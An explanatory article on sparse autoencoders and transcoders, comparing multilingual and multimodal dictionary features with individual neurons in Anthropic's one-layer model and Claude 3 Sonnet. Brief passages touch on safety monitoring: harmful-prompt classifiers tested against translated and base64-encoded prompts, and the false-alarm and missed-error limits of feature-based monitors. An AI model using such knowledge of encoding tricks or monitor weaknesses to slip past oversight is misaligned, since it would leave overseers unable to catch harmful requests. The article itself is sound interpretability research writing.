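# Multilingual and multimodal sparse autoencoder features compared with individual neurons

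## Neurons, dictionary features and what it means to share one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers in the field need a unit of analysis, some part of the network small enough to describe in words. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single computing unit of the network, but since 2023 many researchers have instead used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These are small auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries, called dictionary features or simply features, from a large learned dictionary. A concept here is the thing a unit stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the plural. Researchers have reported features that activate for one concept in many languages, and some that activate for both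 a text about a thing and a photograph of it. Individual neurons are usually thought to correspond this cleanly to a single concept only rarely.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The numbers a network computes from a particular input are its activations, while its weights stay the same for every input.

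Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

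$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP. This running sum is the residual stream.

Neurons sit inside the MLP. The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number on its own, and maps the results back into the residual stream. In the original transformer the function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each of the numbers that come out is the activation of one neuron. (Some papers also use "neuron" for the units of a sparse autoencoder. Here the word always means a unit of the network under study.)

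The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a special set of axes and gives some reason to hope that a single neuron means something. The axes of the residual stream are not special in this way, as *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains. Every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a weight matrix. If we apply any invertible transformation to the stream and correct all those matrices to match, the network computes the same function with different coordinates. So there is no more reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful than any other direction.

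Large transformers depart slightly from this, because a few coordinates have values up to twenty times larger than the rest. The same three researchers ruled out layer normalisation as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts weights coordinate by coordinate. Models they trained with a randomly rotated residual stream performed as well as the ordinary model, so the special coordinates seem to be a by-product of training that the network doesn't need.

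### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A monosemantic unit responds to one concept, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For a neuron to count as polysemantic, Barez and colleagues also require that changing its activation affects the model's behaviour for both concepts.

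The best-known explanation for why one neuron responds to many concepts is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in very small networks. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, with the directions nearly but not exactly orthogonal. Each neuron then contributes to many directions and so responds to many concepts. The overlap between directions causes errors, called interference, which are tolerable only if most concepts are absent from most inputs, as most languages are absent from any one sentence. In the paper's smallest example, a network had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts often appeared together, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with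 their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

The hypothesis remains unproven for large language models, and polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because they can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with one neuron and four equally common concepts, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron activates only for A, the network predicts A's next token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron activates for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no concepts are stored in overlapping directions.

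### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts lie along directions that match no single neuron, researchers have to find those directions. To do so with an SAE, they run the model on a large body of text, record the activation vector $x$ at one chosen place (such as the residual stream after a middle layer), and train the SAE to rebuild $x$ from a few parts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses the following version.

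The encoder gives every feature $i$ an activation. It takes the dot product of $x$ with that feature's encoder weights $w_i$, adds a bias $b_i$, and applies ReLU:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder then adds up the feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

$F$ is the dictionary size, usually many times the length of $x$. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

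$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to each feature's activation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

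A toy example has a two-dimensional activation space and a dictionary of three features, for bridges, plurals and legal terms. Each feature's encoder weights equal its direction, all biases are zero, and the input is $x = (-1.1,\ 1.7)$.

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with $x$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0) | −1.10 | 0 |
| Plurals | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Legal terms | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.70 | 0 |

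Only the plural feature is active. The reconstruction is 2.02 × (−0.6, 0.8), or about (−1.21, 1.62), with a squared error of about 0.02. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.20. The first coordinate of $x$ changes with all three concepts, increasing for bridges and decreasing for the other two, so anyone looking only at that coordinate would call it polysemantic.

The example also shows why sparsity is necessary. If bridges and plurals are both present at strength 2, then $x$ = (0.8, 1.6). The encoder returns 0.8 for each instead of 2, because the two directions point partly against each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, makes the general point that a feature in superposition is useful to the extent that its value can be read back despite the interference.

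An SAE is trained without concept labels. A person or a language model labels the features afterwards, for example as "plurals", by inspecting the inputs that activate each one most strongly. The penalty also pulls activations below their proper size (in the table, 1.97 would give a slightly lower loss than 2.02), and newer designs correct for this. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any activation below a learned threshold and leaves the rest unchanged, while a top-k SAE keeps only the *k* largest. Features that never activate, even on a very large sample, are called "dead". The others are "alive", and only they add anything to a dictionary. Which features an SAE learns depends partly on the training run. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining with a different random seed often reproduces fewer than half of the features, and frequent, clear-cut ones are the most likely to reappear.

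### Transcoders

An SAE takes in a vector and rebuilds the same vector. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target: it takes in what an MLP takes in and learns to produce what the MLP puts out. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it on

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

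where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of its feature activations. An SAE feature describes something present in the activations at one point. A transcoder feature stands in for a piece of the computation, and researchers can follow its effect on later features through the weights. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the input, times the dot product of its direction with the later feature's encoder weights, which does not.

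A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea to the whole model. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with the reconstructions of their largest cross-layer transcoder, and the most likely next token stayed the same on half of their test prompts. They kept only prompts that the model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which makes the test harder. They warn that the substitute may reach the same output by a different mechanism, and they check its workings by perturbing the original model.

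### Three things that "shared" can mean

A researcher who calls a feature shared across English and Finnish, or across captions and photographs, may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the same dictionary unit activates in both cases, that the concept has the same direction inside the model in both, or that the model uses that direction the same way in both.

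The test for a shared unit is to present the same content in several languages, or as text and as image, and record whether the same dictionary entry activates. The test needs unrelated inputs as a control, since a feature that activated on nearly everything would also pass. Templeton and colleagues call the corresponding requirement specificity, meaning that when the feature is active, the concept is reliably present. A negative result is harder to interpret because larger dictionaries tend to split a feature into narrower ones, and a specific feature can absorb cases that belong to a general one. A unit may therefore fail to activate on Finnish text for reasons that have more to do with the dictionary than with the model.

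Two languages or modalities can activate the same unit even if they represent a concept in different directions. In the toy dictionary, suppose that English plurals produce the activation (0, 2) and Finnish plurals (−2, 1.5). Both inputs activate only the plural feature, at 1.6 and 2.4, yet the two vectors lie 53 degrees apart, and this difference in direction appears only in the reconstruction error. The feature has a single direction $d_i$ by construction, so inspecting $d_i$ cannot show whether the concept's direction is shared. The investigator has to estimate that direction separately in each language or modality. One way is to subtract the average activation on Finnish sentences without plurals from the average on Finnish sentences with them, do the same in English, and compute the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. Directions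 for unrelated concepts, estimated in the same way, provide a baseline.

A claim of shared use calls for intervention. Steering means setting a feature's activation by hand and observing the change in the model's output. To move a feature from its actual activation $c$ to a chosen value $c'$, the experimenter replaces the activation vector $x$ with

$$x' = x + (c' - c)\, d_i$$

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) apply this formula to many features at once. They ran a small model on a sentence about Alice and Bob, copied in feature activations from a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and measured how far the prediction moved towards the one for the altered sentence. Barez and colleagues list three questions for such experiments: whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses,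 whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether its effects match the concept and nothing else. To support a claim about sharing, the experimenter must ask these questions in each language or modality, because a plural feature might control verb agreement in English while nothing later in the network uses it in Finnish. Removal is a better test of what the model normally relies on, because a strong push along a direction can change the output even if the model seldom uses that direction.

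Interventions can also test a feature's label. Bricken and colleagues point out that the SAE's loss does not depend on a feature's effects on the model's output, so effects that fit the label are independent evidence for it.

### A fair comparison with neurons

The claim that features are shared and neurons are not holds only if both kinds of unit went through the same test on the same inputs. Cunningham and colleagues ran this sort of comparison, scoring 150 units of each kind with one automated procedure. A language model writes a description of a unit from text that activates it, then uses the description to predict the unit's activations on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. They compared dictionary features with the axes of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by principal and independent component analysis. The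 features scored clearly higher than the alternatives in the early layers, about the same as independent component analysis by layer 4, and barely higher than the alternatives in the last layer. Outscoring the axes of the residual stream shows little, because there is little reason to expect those axes to be meaningful. A test of neurons should use the MLP, where neurons proper are found.

Blind rating guards against a different bias. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features and judged whether each was interpretable without knowing its kind. They rated 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a gap too small to rank the two methods. The same protocol would also work for neurons, which the experiment did not include.

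Neurons also need a sensible activation cut-off, because MLP neurons activate densely and dictionary features sparsely. If any non-zero activation counts as a response, almost every neuron will seem to respond to unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons become easier to interpret at higher activations, and for their baseline they set activations below a threshold to zero. How neurons and features are selected matters as much as the cut-off. An investigator who searches millions of features for the one that best tracks a concept across ten languages should also search all the neurons, and allow for the larger pool producing more good matches by chance.

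## A one-layer language model whose neuron mixes Korean text, citations and web requests

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a comparison of neurons and dictionary features in a one-layer transformer. Anthropic's later studies of larger models start from this one. The team chose such a small network because it probably represents fewer concepts than a large model, so a modest dictionary might find most of them, and because training it for a very long time takes little compute. Its MLP is also the last step before the output, which makes each feature's effect on the predicted next token easy to calculate.

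The transformer had 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and the team trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They then recorded the neurons' activations on 8 billion tokens and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on them. Most of the analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never activated on a sample of 100 million tokens, and the team set aside 292 more that activated on fewer than one token in a million. That leaves 3,636 features, about seven for every neuron.

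To measure how much of the MLP's work the dictionary captured, they replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and 94.5 per cent with a dictionary of 131,072 features. The team regards these percentages as overestimates because the baseline, a model whose MLP outputs nothing, is unusually bad.

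### The mixed neuron

One of the 512 neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. The evidence comes from directly inspecting the text on which it activates, which the team made public in displays for both neurons and features. The team gives no figures for how much of this neuron's activity each kind of text accounts for.

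A neuron looks mixed when several features in the dictionary have directions with sizeable entries for that neuron and are active on different texts. This causes little confusion if those texts rarely occur together. Bricken and colleagues list HTTP requests among the things that have their own features, but they don't trace the neuron's four kinds of text to particular features. Their detailed measurements are for a different case, text in Arabic script.

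### The Arabic-script feature

One feature in the dictionary activates on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use the Arabic script. To test that label on millions of tokens, Bricken and colleagues needed an automatic way to recognise the script. They gave each string $s$ a score, which Bayes' rule puts in a convenient form:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

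They set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character in the string belongs to the Arabic blocks of Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, and to 10⁻¹⁰ if any character does not. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, so a wholly Arabic string scores about 6.6 and any other complete string about −16. For tokens that encode only part of a character, the team estimated the probability from how often the token appeared in Arabic text.

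Of the tokens on which the feature was active, 81 per cent were in Arabic script, against a base rate of 0.13 per cent. This share rose from 25 per cent when the feature was barely active to 98 per cent when its activation was above 5. These figures count punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts as non-Arabic, so they probably understate the feature's specificity somewhat. Errors at low activations matter less, because in a one-layer model a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation.

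The feature was less sensitive, meaning that it was often inactive on Arabic text. In one sample it was inactive on all five occurrences of the prefix *al-* ("the"), where a different Arabic-script feature activated instead. When a character was split into two tokens, it activated only on the last, and another feature activated on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the script score was 0.74, which reflects both missed Arabic text and activation on other text. The dictionary therefore separates Arabic script from everything else, but it uses several features to do so.

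The team then looked for a neuron that did the same thing, in case the SAE had only rediscovered one. Only one neuron had any Arabic script among its 20 strongest examples. One of those examples was in Arabic, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic. In the feature's direction, 27 neurons had entries of at least 0.1 in absolute value. The three largest were negative, so the feature lowers those three neurons' activations in the reconstruction. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's over the same 40 million tokens responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic makes up a small part of its activity, and many of the tokens it promotes are Russian or Korean. Someone studying only the neurons would have had little chance of noticing that the model treats Arabic script separately.

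A feature could describe the training text without affecting the model's output, so the team ran the model on Arabic text up to the MLP, subtracted the feature's contribution at every token, and let the rest of the computation continue. The model got worse at predicting the Arabic tokens, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. In the opposite experiment, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held the feature at the highest activation they had observed. The model then generated text that fitted the label. Both results support the claim that the model uses this feature to predict Arabic script.

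The feature also reappeared in a second transformer, which the team trained on the same data from a different random starting point. The closest feature in that model's dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with the original.

### How features and neurons scored

The Arabic feature was hand-picked because its script is easy to detect. For a broader comparison, one author scored a random set of units without knowing which were neurons and which were features. He formed a hypothesis about each unit and gave it up to 14 points based on his confidence in it, its specificity, and how well it fitted the text that activated the unit and the tokens the unit promoted. His rough threshold for calling a unit quite interpretable was a score above 8.

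The team also used Claude 2 to run the automated description-and-prediction test on both features and neurons. Claude described each unit from 49 examples of its activity, then predicted its activation on 540 tokens, nine from each of 60 further examples. The predictions matched the true activations much better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude used only the description to predict which of 100 tokens the unit would make more likely. The unit did promote half of them, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

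| Comparison | Sample | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score out of 14, median | 412 activation ranges from 162 units | 12 | 0 |
| Accuracy on promoted tokens, mean | 100 tokens per unit | 74% | 58% |
| Correlation with closest match in the second transformer, median | about 41 million tokens | 0.72 | 0.46 |

A median of 0 means that for the typical neuron the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis. The team divided each unit's activations into 11 equal ranges between zero and its maximum and drew examples from all of them, because many neurons that respond to several things seem to respond to only one in their strongest examples alone. This is a harder test for neurons than one with an activation cut-off would be. On random tokens, an average of 54 per cent of the neurons' activations were zero, compared with 88 per cent of the features'.

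The automated activation scores are less trustworthy than the human ones. According to the paper's appendix, the test examples contained far more active tokens than ordinary text does. When the team reweighted the examples to correct for this, many features' scores fell to near zero, while the neurons' scores fell relatively little. The team attributes this to how rarely features activate, typically on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. After reweighting, nearly all of a feature's score depends on tokens where it is inactive, so a few false predictions of activity ruin the score. That explanation seems reasonable, but it also means that Claude's descriptions were often too loose for predicting when a feature would activate in ordinary text.

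The other reason comes from a control experiment in which the team shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices, destroying whatever the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The shuffled model's features had a higher median activation score than the real model's. Many of them responded to one particular token, such as "span" or "file", which made them very easy to describe. Among the remaining features, the real model's scored better, and the shuffled model's scored about as well as neurons. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes the general problem, and notes that individual neurons can be polysemantic even in a randomly initialised network. The test on promoted tokens is a better guide because it measures effects on the output, and the shuffled model scored at chance on it. Human scores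 also favoured the trained model.

Other researchers obtained broadly similar results. Cunningham and colleagues found many features in MLP layers that were more interpretable than the neurons, though dead features were a serious problem in their SAEs. In some dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features were active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons. Neel Nanda, in a replication that Bricken and colleagues published alongside their paper, trained an SAE on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the SAE's features were interpretable. He also found that a single neuron accounted well for 4 per cent of the feature directions, that two to ten neurons accounted well for another 4 per cent, and that the other 92 per cent were spread over many neurons.

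### One script at a time

The Arabic-script feature activates in at least three languages, Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, but the common element here is their alphabet. The test sorted tokens by their characters, not their meaning, and the feature makes more characters of the same kind likely, including the fragments of characters that the tokeniser produces. The dictionary's Hebrew feature behaves in much the same way. The neuron that best matches it, with a correlation of only 0.1, is also the one that best matches the Arabic feature. A smaller dictionary, of 512 features, has separate features for French and German.

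All of these features tell languages or scripts apart, while a shared feature would respond to what a French sentence and its Arabic translation have in common. Bricken and colleagues did not test translated sentences, and there are reasons to expect that they would have found few shared features in a one-layer model.

The main reason is that the MLP's output goes straight into the scores for the next token. If the model had one feature for largeness, active in both English and French, that feature would raise the scores of "big" and "grand" together, and no later layer could choose between them. A separate feature for French would have to favor "grand" by raising the scores of all French words. Bricken and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the word "the" in physics texts. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, it could only add a boost for tokens that usually follow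 "the" to a boost for tokens common in physics, whereas a single feature for "the" in physics allows a sharper prediction.

The difference can be large in a toy vocabulary of 1,000 English and 1,000 French words. Suppose the largeness feature adds 3 to the scores of "big" and "grand", the French feature adds 3 to every French word, and all other scores are zero. "Grand" then scores 6 and the other 999 French words score 3 each, so the standard conversion of scores into probabilities gives "grand" only about 2 per cent. A single feature for largeness in French, adding 6 to "grand" and nothing to any other word, would give it about 17 per cent. A stronger largeness feature would make up some of the difference, so the example shows a disadvantage of shared features but doesn't rule them out.

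The model also has little opportunity to recognise a shared concept. Its MLP sees each token after only one round of attention, which is not much processing for working out that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. Matching single words across languages would be easier, but the MLP would contribute little, since the model can learn which token tends to follow another without it. Arabic script also made up only 0.13 per cent of the training data, so better predictions in it would hardly have changed the overall loss.

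A larger dictionary for the same model contains the features that come closest to representing things in the world, including one each for Australia, Canada and Africa. These features also work by predicting particular words, here the names of places in those regions. A middle layer of a deeper network has less need to predict a word directly, because later layers can still turn a general concept into the right word in the right language. Templeton and colleagues applied the method to such a layer eight months later.

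## Claude 3 Sonnet: features that respond in many languages and to images

Claude 3 Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized production model in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published their study of it. Because the model could translate and take images as input, the team could look for features that activate for one concept in several languages, or in both text and images. They reported finding many such features. They also reported that randomly chosen neurons were harder to interpret than randomly chosen features. These two findings come from separate experiments on different units, so they provide only limited evidence about neurons.

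### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model because they expected to find abstract features in the middle layers. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP, so training SAEs on it takes less compute. They also hoped these SAEs would fully recover concepts that a large model spreads over neurons in several layers. The training text resembled the model's pretraining text and included no images or conversations in the dialogue format people use with Claude.

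| Dictionary | Features trained | Dead | Alive, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The features therefore leave up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained, and an experiment on features alone cannot detect anything the model represents there. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs.

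### What the bridge feature responds to

The best-known feature in the 34M dictionary activates on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. In the one-layer model, the team could check a label such as "Arabic script" by counting characters, but that method doesn't work for a bridge. Instead, they asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate how well a feature's description fitted the text on which it was active, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (cleanly identified by the description). Claude rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The team had picked all four for their straightforward meanings, so the results don't show how well descriptions fit typical features.

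Claude rated all the strong activations as highly consistent with the labels, but weaker activations fit them less well. The bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The transit feature, which covers trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, was weakly active on instructions about which holes to use when fitting mechanical parts.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post from the weeks after the paper, objects to naming features after their strongest examples. Weak activations are much more common than strong ones, and by the team's own ratings the median text that activates the bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. Reading the numbers off a graph by eye, the critic estimated that the name fits fewer than 10 per cent of the feature's activations. This is a worry for monitoring, because shutting a system down whenever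 its code-error feature was active would cause a great many false alarms, and raising the threshold would let some real errors through.

Templeton and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most and that they did not expect very weak ones to be especially meaningful. They had also found that rounding weak activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. A commenter on the blog post suggested weighting each activation by its size. For example, suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens, of which 10 are about the bridge, with activations of 0.8, and 90 are about other things, with activations of 0.05. The feature's name fits 10 per cent of the activations but 64 per cent of the total activity (8 out of 12.5).

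Weighting by size makes sense if larger activations affect the output more. The commenter reported that removing small activations harms a model's predictions less than removing large ones, but that the small ones still matter. The team's evidence about rounding concerns reconstruction error, which does not directly measure effects on the output, so their answer is plausible but incomplete. A feature's activation on a Greek sentence or a photograph is therefore weak evidence of sharing unless the activation is strong.

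### One bridge in six translations

The main evidence on languages is a test of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The team took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and deleted any English in parentheses. They then ranked the features of the 34M dictionary by average activation over each sentence. The bridge feature ranked first in all six languages.

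Simple string matching can't explain this, because the six written names have almost nothing in common. The Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese names translate the words "golden gate". The Greek sentence spells the sound of the English name in Greek letters, and the Japanese and Korean sentences use both methods. Most of the sentences also mention San Francisco and describe a suspension bridge over a strait. Those clues would fit a feature for San Francisco or for suspension bridges equally well, but the most specific feature still came first. Unlike the Arabic-script feature of the one-layer model, which responded to an alphabet, this feature responds to the same bridge described in different scripts.

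The team called this a basic check of sensitivity, which they had not found a rigorous way to measure for abstract concepts. A famous landmark in the opening line of an encyclopedia article is an easy case. They reported no control sentences, such as the opening line of an article on another suspension bridge in the same six languages, which would have shown whether the feature distinguishes this bridge from similar ones in Greek as well as in English.

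Some less famous concepts also have features that respond across languages. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active in the dictionary. The second most active responds to the ordinary word "bridge" in several languages, including Russian. The fourth responds to that word in the names of particular bridges, also in several languages, and its examples include a German bridge. The ordinary noun is a better test of shared meaning than a proper name, because names often sound similar across languages.

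It is unclear how common such features are. Templeton and colleagues wrote that many features are multilingual. Anthropic's announcement of the paper went further, describing the features for cities, people, chemical elements and scientific fields as responding to images of these things and to their names in many languages. Neither publication includes a count of such features or a test of randomly chosen features on translated text.

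In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, some on the activations of a whole collection of features and others on the raw residual stream. They then tested the classifiers on prompts translated into other languages, including Korean and Hebrew, or converted into encodings such as base64. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The feature classifier scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90, a wider gap than on the original prompts.

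This suggests that features carry over to new languages somewhat better than the model's raw residual stream activations do. It is weaker evidence about any single feature, since a classifier can combine many features and make up for those that fail in Hebrew. The test set also mixed translations with encodings, so the gap can't be attributed to languages alone, and the dictionary had been trained on extra biology text. The group presented the work as preliminary and did not make clear whether the result came from Claude 3 Sonnet or a smaller model they also used. The comparison did not include neurons.

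### Programming languages

The team's results for code were less favourable. Features for basic Python syntax carried over in part to related programming languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. The team suspected that more abstract features would span more languages, and had found one concrete example, a feature for errors in code.

The team first noticed the code-error feature because it was active on a misspelled variable name in a short Python function. It was also active on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, a language whose syntax is very different from Python's, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it is not a general typo detector. The feature was active on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, and its strongest examples in ordinary data included array overflows and programs that exit with an error. The team does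 not call it *the* error feature because they suspect that the model has many features for different kinds of errors.

One example, set against a family of counterexamples, is weak evidence that more abstract features are more widely shared across programming languages. The pattern does have a natural explanation, though. A feature for a particular piece of Python syntax helps to predict Python, but Haskell rarely has the same piece in the same place. A bug has similar consequences in most languages, because running the code tends to produce an error message.

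### Photographs and a dictionary trained on text

All four of the features that Claude rated were also active on relevant images. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, was active on photographs of the bridge. Some features were strongly active on many pictures regardless of content, so the team removed every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Among the remaining features, the bridge feature was the most active on an image of the Golden Gate Bridge. The next two respond to places and things in San Francisco, including its phone numbers, and the fourth responds to landmarks and nature trails.

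Two features related to security gave stranger results. One activates on code with security vulnerabilities and on images of people bypassing security measures. The other activates on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It also activates on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for devices that record keystrokes, and jewellery with a USB drive inside. These images share the idea of secret access, which is more abstract than the shape of a bridge.

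The dictionary trained only on text, so the image matches are stronger evidence than they would be if it had trained on captions and photographs together. Training on photographs could have adjusted a feature's encoder weights $w_i$ until the feature responded to two unrelated directions, one for text and one for images, and the sharing would then be partly a product of the dictionary's training. Because text alone determined $w_i$ and the bias $b_i$, a photograph can activate the bridge feature only if the model itself gives the photograph's activation vector a large enough component along $w_i$. The six translations are weaker evidence in this respect because the training text almost certainly included other languages, without which a feature for "bridge" in several languages would hardly have formed.

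As with English and Finnish plurals in the toy dictionary, a feature that is active on both text and images doesn't show that the model represents them in the same direction. If that dictionary had a third coordinate that text never uses, the plural feature's encoder weights would be (−0.6, 0.8, 0). A photograph of several dogs with the activation vector (0, 0, 4) would not activate the feature. A photograph with the vector (−1, 0.5, 4) would activate it at 1.0, even though that vector points 76 degrees away from the feature's direction and lies mostly along the image-only coordinate. An SAE trained on text would leave most of that vector unexplained. Templeton and colleagues didn't report how well their SAEs reconstruct image activations, which would have shown how much of an image's representation the text features capture.

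The selection of images is another weakness. The team chose them by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and had a tool for finding the images that most strongly activate a given feature. Such a search shows that relevant images can activate a feature, but not how often irrelevant ones do. Starting from an image and finding its most active features is a more convincing test, because the dictionary has about 12 million alive features and the bridge feature is very unlikely to rank first on a picture of the bridge by accident. However, the team described this test for only one photograph, with one control image. They said the image results made them optimistic that features would keep their meaning on unfamiliar inputs, but called the observation very preliminary.

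### Steering and removal

The team steered the model by setting one feature to a chosen value at every token position. To get interesting results, they usually had to set the feature outside the range observed in the training text, but extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, made the model produce nonsense.

When the team set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. According to Anthropic's announcement, it answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", where it would normally have said that it is an AI model without a body. When the team set the transit feature to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The team had labelled both features from the text that activates them and intervened on prompts where they were inactive, so the labels predicted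 effects that had not been used to choose them.

Setting the code-error feature to three times its maximum activation made the model produce an error message for a correct Python function. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model give the result that a faulty function would have returned without the bug. The feature was also active on errors in C and Scheme, but the steering examples were in Python, and those for the bridge feature were in English. The evidence that the model uses these shared features therefore comes from one language at a time, although the features respond to several languages and to images.

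Templeton and colleagues gave the model an incomplete sentence about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. They then set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. The five features with the largest effects were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are roughly the concepts a person would use to reach the answer. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most strongly active. On this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it was 0.12.

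This matters for the Wikipedia test, which ranked features by activation. The bridge feature's first place shows that it is very active on the Greek sentence, but not whether the model relies on it to continue the Greek text. The low correlation of 0.12 is across different features, so it doesn't contradict the team's view that a given feature's strong activations matter most.

The team also tried steering without an SAE. For each of seven concepts, they estimated a direction by subtracting averages over a few examples, then steered the model along it. This worked about as well as the feature for two concepts and failed for the other five. They acknowledged that the simpler method might work as well as the features if given more examples. They did not try steering with neurons.

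Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, an October 2024 follow-up on the same model, reported less encouraging results. Researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and political views and ran standard tests of knowledge and bias on the steered model. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions held up for steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If those units match the earlier paper's, the bridge demonstration was well outside the range in which the model works properly.

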